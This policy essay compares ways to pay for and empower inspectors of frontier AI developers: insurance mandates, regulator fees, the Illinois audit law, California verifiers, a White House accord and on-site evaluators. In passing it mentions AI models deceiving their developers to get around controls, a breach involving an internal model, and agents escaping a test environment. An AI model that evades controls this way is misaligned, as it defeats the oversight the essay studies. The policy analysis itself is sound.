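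In the nuclear industry, by contrast, liability premiums are much smaller than the regulator's fees. At the average premium of about $1.5 million, the roughly 55 American reactor sites pay a little over $80 million a year for liability cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed fees for 2026 are ten times as much, at about $820 million, and such fees cover roughly 85% of its budget. Some of that money pays for licensing new designs and regulating other users of nuclear material. Still, if insurers spent the full 30% of premiums on engineers, that would be about $25 million, or 3% of what the regulator collects.

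Split among five AI developers, $820 million would be $164 million each, which is in the middle of Trout's range for the premium. About the same amount of money would therefore buy each developer $2 billion of cover or fund an agency the size of the nuclear regulator.

If the only aim were to hire inspectors, a fee would be much cheaper. Five developers could raise $50 million for a public agency by paying $10 million each. To raise the same amount through insurance, they would have to pay up to $200 million each. The other $190 million would compensate victims and pay investors to take on the risk, and a mutual would return any surplus. The case for insurance therefore depends on the compensation and on the insurer's reasons to inspect well. Illinois has made a small start with fees. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, reports that from 2027 frontier developers there must pay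 a fee with their annual disclosure statement.

### Who hires the inspector

Several newer arrangements would also make developers pay for outside scrutiny, but without insurance. They differ mostly in who picks the inspector and what the inspector stands to lose.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | What access it has | Who sees the findings | What it loses by missing a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
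| Trout's insurer | The insurer | Whatever the policy requires | The insurer and the developer | Up to $2bn per developer |
| Agency paid by fees | The government | Whatever the law grants | The agency, and often the public | Reputation |
| Illinois audit | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | Future business |
| California verifier | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer | Future business, perhaps its state designation |
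| White House accord | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | A committee of the developer's board | Future business |
| Evaluator inside the laboratory | Depends on the scheme | Regular presence on site | Depends on the scheme | Depends on who pays it |

Only the insurer stands to lose a large sum. The others have reputations to protect, which may be enough to keep a well-known firm careful, but when catastrophes are rare, a reputation can survive years of careless work.

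### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement covers companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, but the audit provisions don't stop it from hiring a friendlier firm the next year.

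The Act also forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. This rule is sensible for accountants, but it would probably disqualify the developer's insurer, which has a large stake in whether the developer causes an accident, and would surely disqualify a mutual that the developers own. Illinois tries to keep the inspector honest by removing any financial stake, while Trout wants the inspector's stake to be as large as possible. The two approaches can coexist, because the insurer can read the auditor's report and send its own engineers to check the parts that worry it.

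The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, which largely means whether it followed its own published safety plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies meet their own standards. The plan has to cover many subjects, including cybersecurity and the internal use of unreleased models, but the developer decides how strict to make it, so a company with a vague plan could pass easily.

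The auditor is entitled to unredacted copies of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The state receives a version with trade secrets and security details removed. Latham & Watkins reports that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the attorney general can bring a case.

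Insurers would learn less from the law than they might hope. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, but it might count under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause applies only if the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Individual reports are also exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so an insurer would have to ask its customer for them or rely on the anonymised totals that the state will publish from 2029.

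Other states have not followed so far. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the NYU centre says negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813 was originally much more favorable to developers. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version gave a developer whose model had a private certificate a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) went further and described the bill as providing "civil immunity". Under that version, a certificate could have replaced part of a developer's liability, which would have given the insurer less reason to inspect.

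Governor Newsom signed a weaker bill in September 2026. The state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A good audit might therefore help a developer defend against a negligence claim, but it would help much less under strict liability.

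Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess. The state must plan for suspending or dropping verifiers that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their work or let their own security lapse. Each verifier must send the state a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to include the faults the verifier found at developers. Earlier versions of the bill also let the state charge verifiers for supervising them. The enacted version doesn't, so by default taxpayers will pay for that work.

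A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register if they check AI systems for compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. The statute set a January 2029 deadline for the registry, and Newsom later ordered it moved up to 2027.

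Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. A congressional discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, may eventually settle the dispute. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the draft would have the federal government license the verifiers that large developers hire.

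An insurer could use this system by making an audit from a designated verifier a condition of cover and choosing the verifier itself. The developer could then no longer pick a lenient auditor, and the insurer wouldn't have to build a full inspection staff.

### The White House accord and evaluators on site

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". In *US AI accord*, Kumari describes four layers of control. The company monitors its own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. One stated aim is to stop models from hacking into other systems.

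The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirements. The auditor reports to directors, who can order changes, so its findings are more useful than a report nobody in charge has to read. But directors owe their duties to the company, and if they decide a danger is worth accepting, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule them.

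Auditors who visit once a year would also have trouble catching a mistake like the one that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment. An auditor who worked in the building might have asked about it beforehand. According to Mondaq, Newsom's September order called for expert advice by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier laboratories. It also called for advice on a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and on wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

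The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each nuclear plant, a practice that goes back decades. Its rules require the operator to give them rent-free offices and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have. The operator may not warn staff that an inspector is on the way. The commission moves inspectors to another plant after a few years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they watch.

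Without similar rights, an AI evaluator would have to let the developer decide which meetings it attended, which models it tested and when it left. Working on site matters less than being able to examine an unreleased model without asking the developer's permission and report the findings to someone outside the company.

### What the money doesn't buy

If each inspector cost $500,000 a year, including computing and travel, $30 million to $50 million would pay for 60 to 100 people. Finding them would be harder than paying them. Trout's mutual would borrow engineers from the developers, but the engineer who knows a model best is often the one who helped build it. Under California's 12-month rule, a registered auditor couldn't use that person to check the same work until a year had passed.

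Overseers' access depends more on law or contract than on money. Illinois auditors can demand materials they need to judge compliance, but the Act doesn't expressly give them access to unreleased models. Developers will send the state their own summaries, normally every three months, of risks from models they use only internally. An insurer could ask for much more as a condition of coverage, and under Trout's mandate the developer would have little choice but to agree.

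The Illinois audit, the California laws and the accord do not give the inspector power to stop a training run, whereas the nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down. The EU AI Office can evaluate models, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn, but these powers mainly cover models on the market, not internal ones like the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

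An insurer could come close to this power if the law required developers to have insurance for training and internal testing as well as for release. The policy would also need a clause that ended cover when the developer ignored a serious warning. Otherwise the insurer could refuse cover only at renewal, and might have to wait months while the model grew more capable.

Even then, the insurer might prefer to keep the customer. At a price of 8%, it would collect $160 million a year from one developer and owe its investors an extra $92 million. The remaining $68 million would cover expected claims as long as the yearly chance of a full $2bn payout stayed below 3.4%. An insurer that put the chance at 2% could expect to make money on the policy, although most people would consider a 2% chance of catastrophe each year far too high. If the risk were higher, the insurer could raise the price, and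 a rich developer would pay it. A public agency would not lose a premium by refusing a developer, though it may face a president or governor who wants the industry to grow.

### Would private inspectors weaken public ones?

Trout cites Anton Leicht's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* on the worry that private oversight could stunt the government's own expertise, and admits that a full answer would need a separate paper.

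This could happen most obviously through funding. A legislator who didn't want to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could point out that private inspectors were already spending several times its 2024 allotment. It could also happen through recruitment, because the insurer and the agency would both want the few people who can test frontier models and don't already work for a developer, and the insurer could offer higher salaries. If the insurer kept its findings confidential, the agency would also learn nothing from the people it had lost.

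In reply, Trout argues that private and public oversight can strengthen each other. Insurers and governments can pool data on incidents, as banks already do for cyberattacks. He also describes insurers as potential "laboratories for future regulation", because they can try out a safety measure on their customers and then lobby to make it compulsory for everyone, as American car insurers did with airbags.

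The record partly supports him. The nuclear regulator still collects ten times what liability insurers do, and Michigan kept inspecting fuel tanks after it closed its public fund. But both industries had working public inspectors before private insurers took on a larger role. In AI, private inspectors could arrive while the public agencies are still small. The airbag example also depends on a federal agency that can judge whether the insurers are right, write a rule and enforce it against companies that object.

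A mandate could build some of that capacity. A levy of 1% on the premiums would raise $6 million to $10 million a year for a public agency, and the law could require the insurer to share its inspection reports with that agency. Developers might then tell the insurer less, for fear that the reports would end up in court. To address a similar fear in American aviation, NASA, which can't punish pilots, collects confidential reports of safety problems. The aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to penalise the people who file them, except after accidents and crimes.
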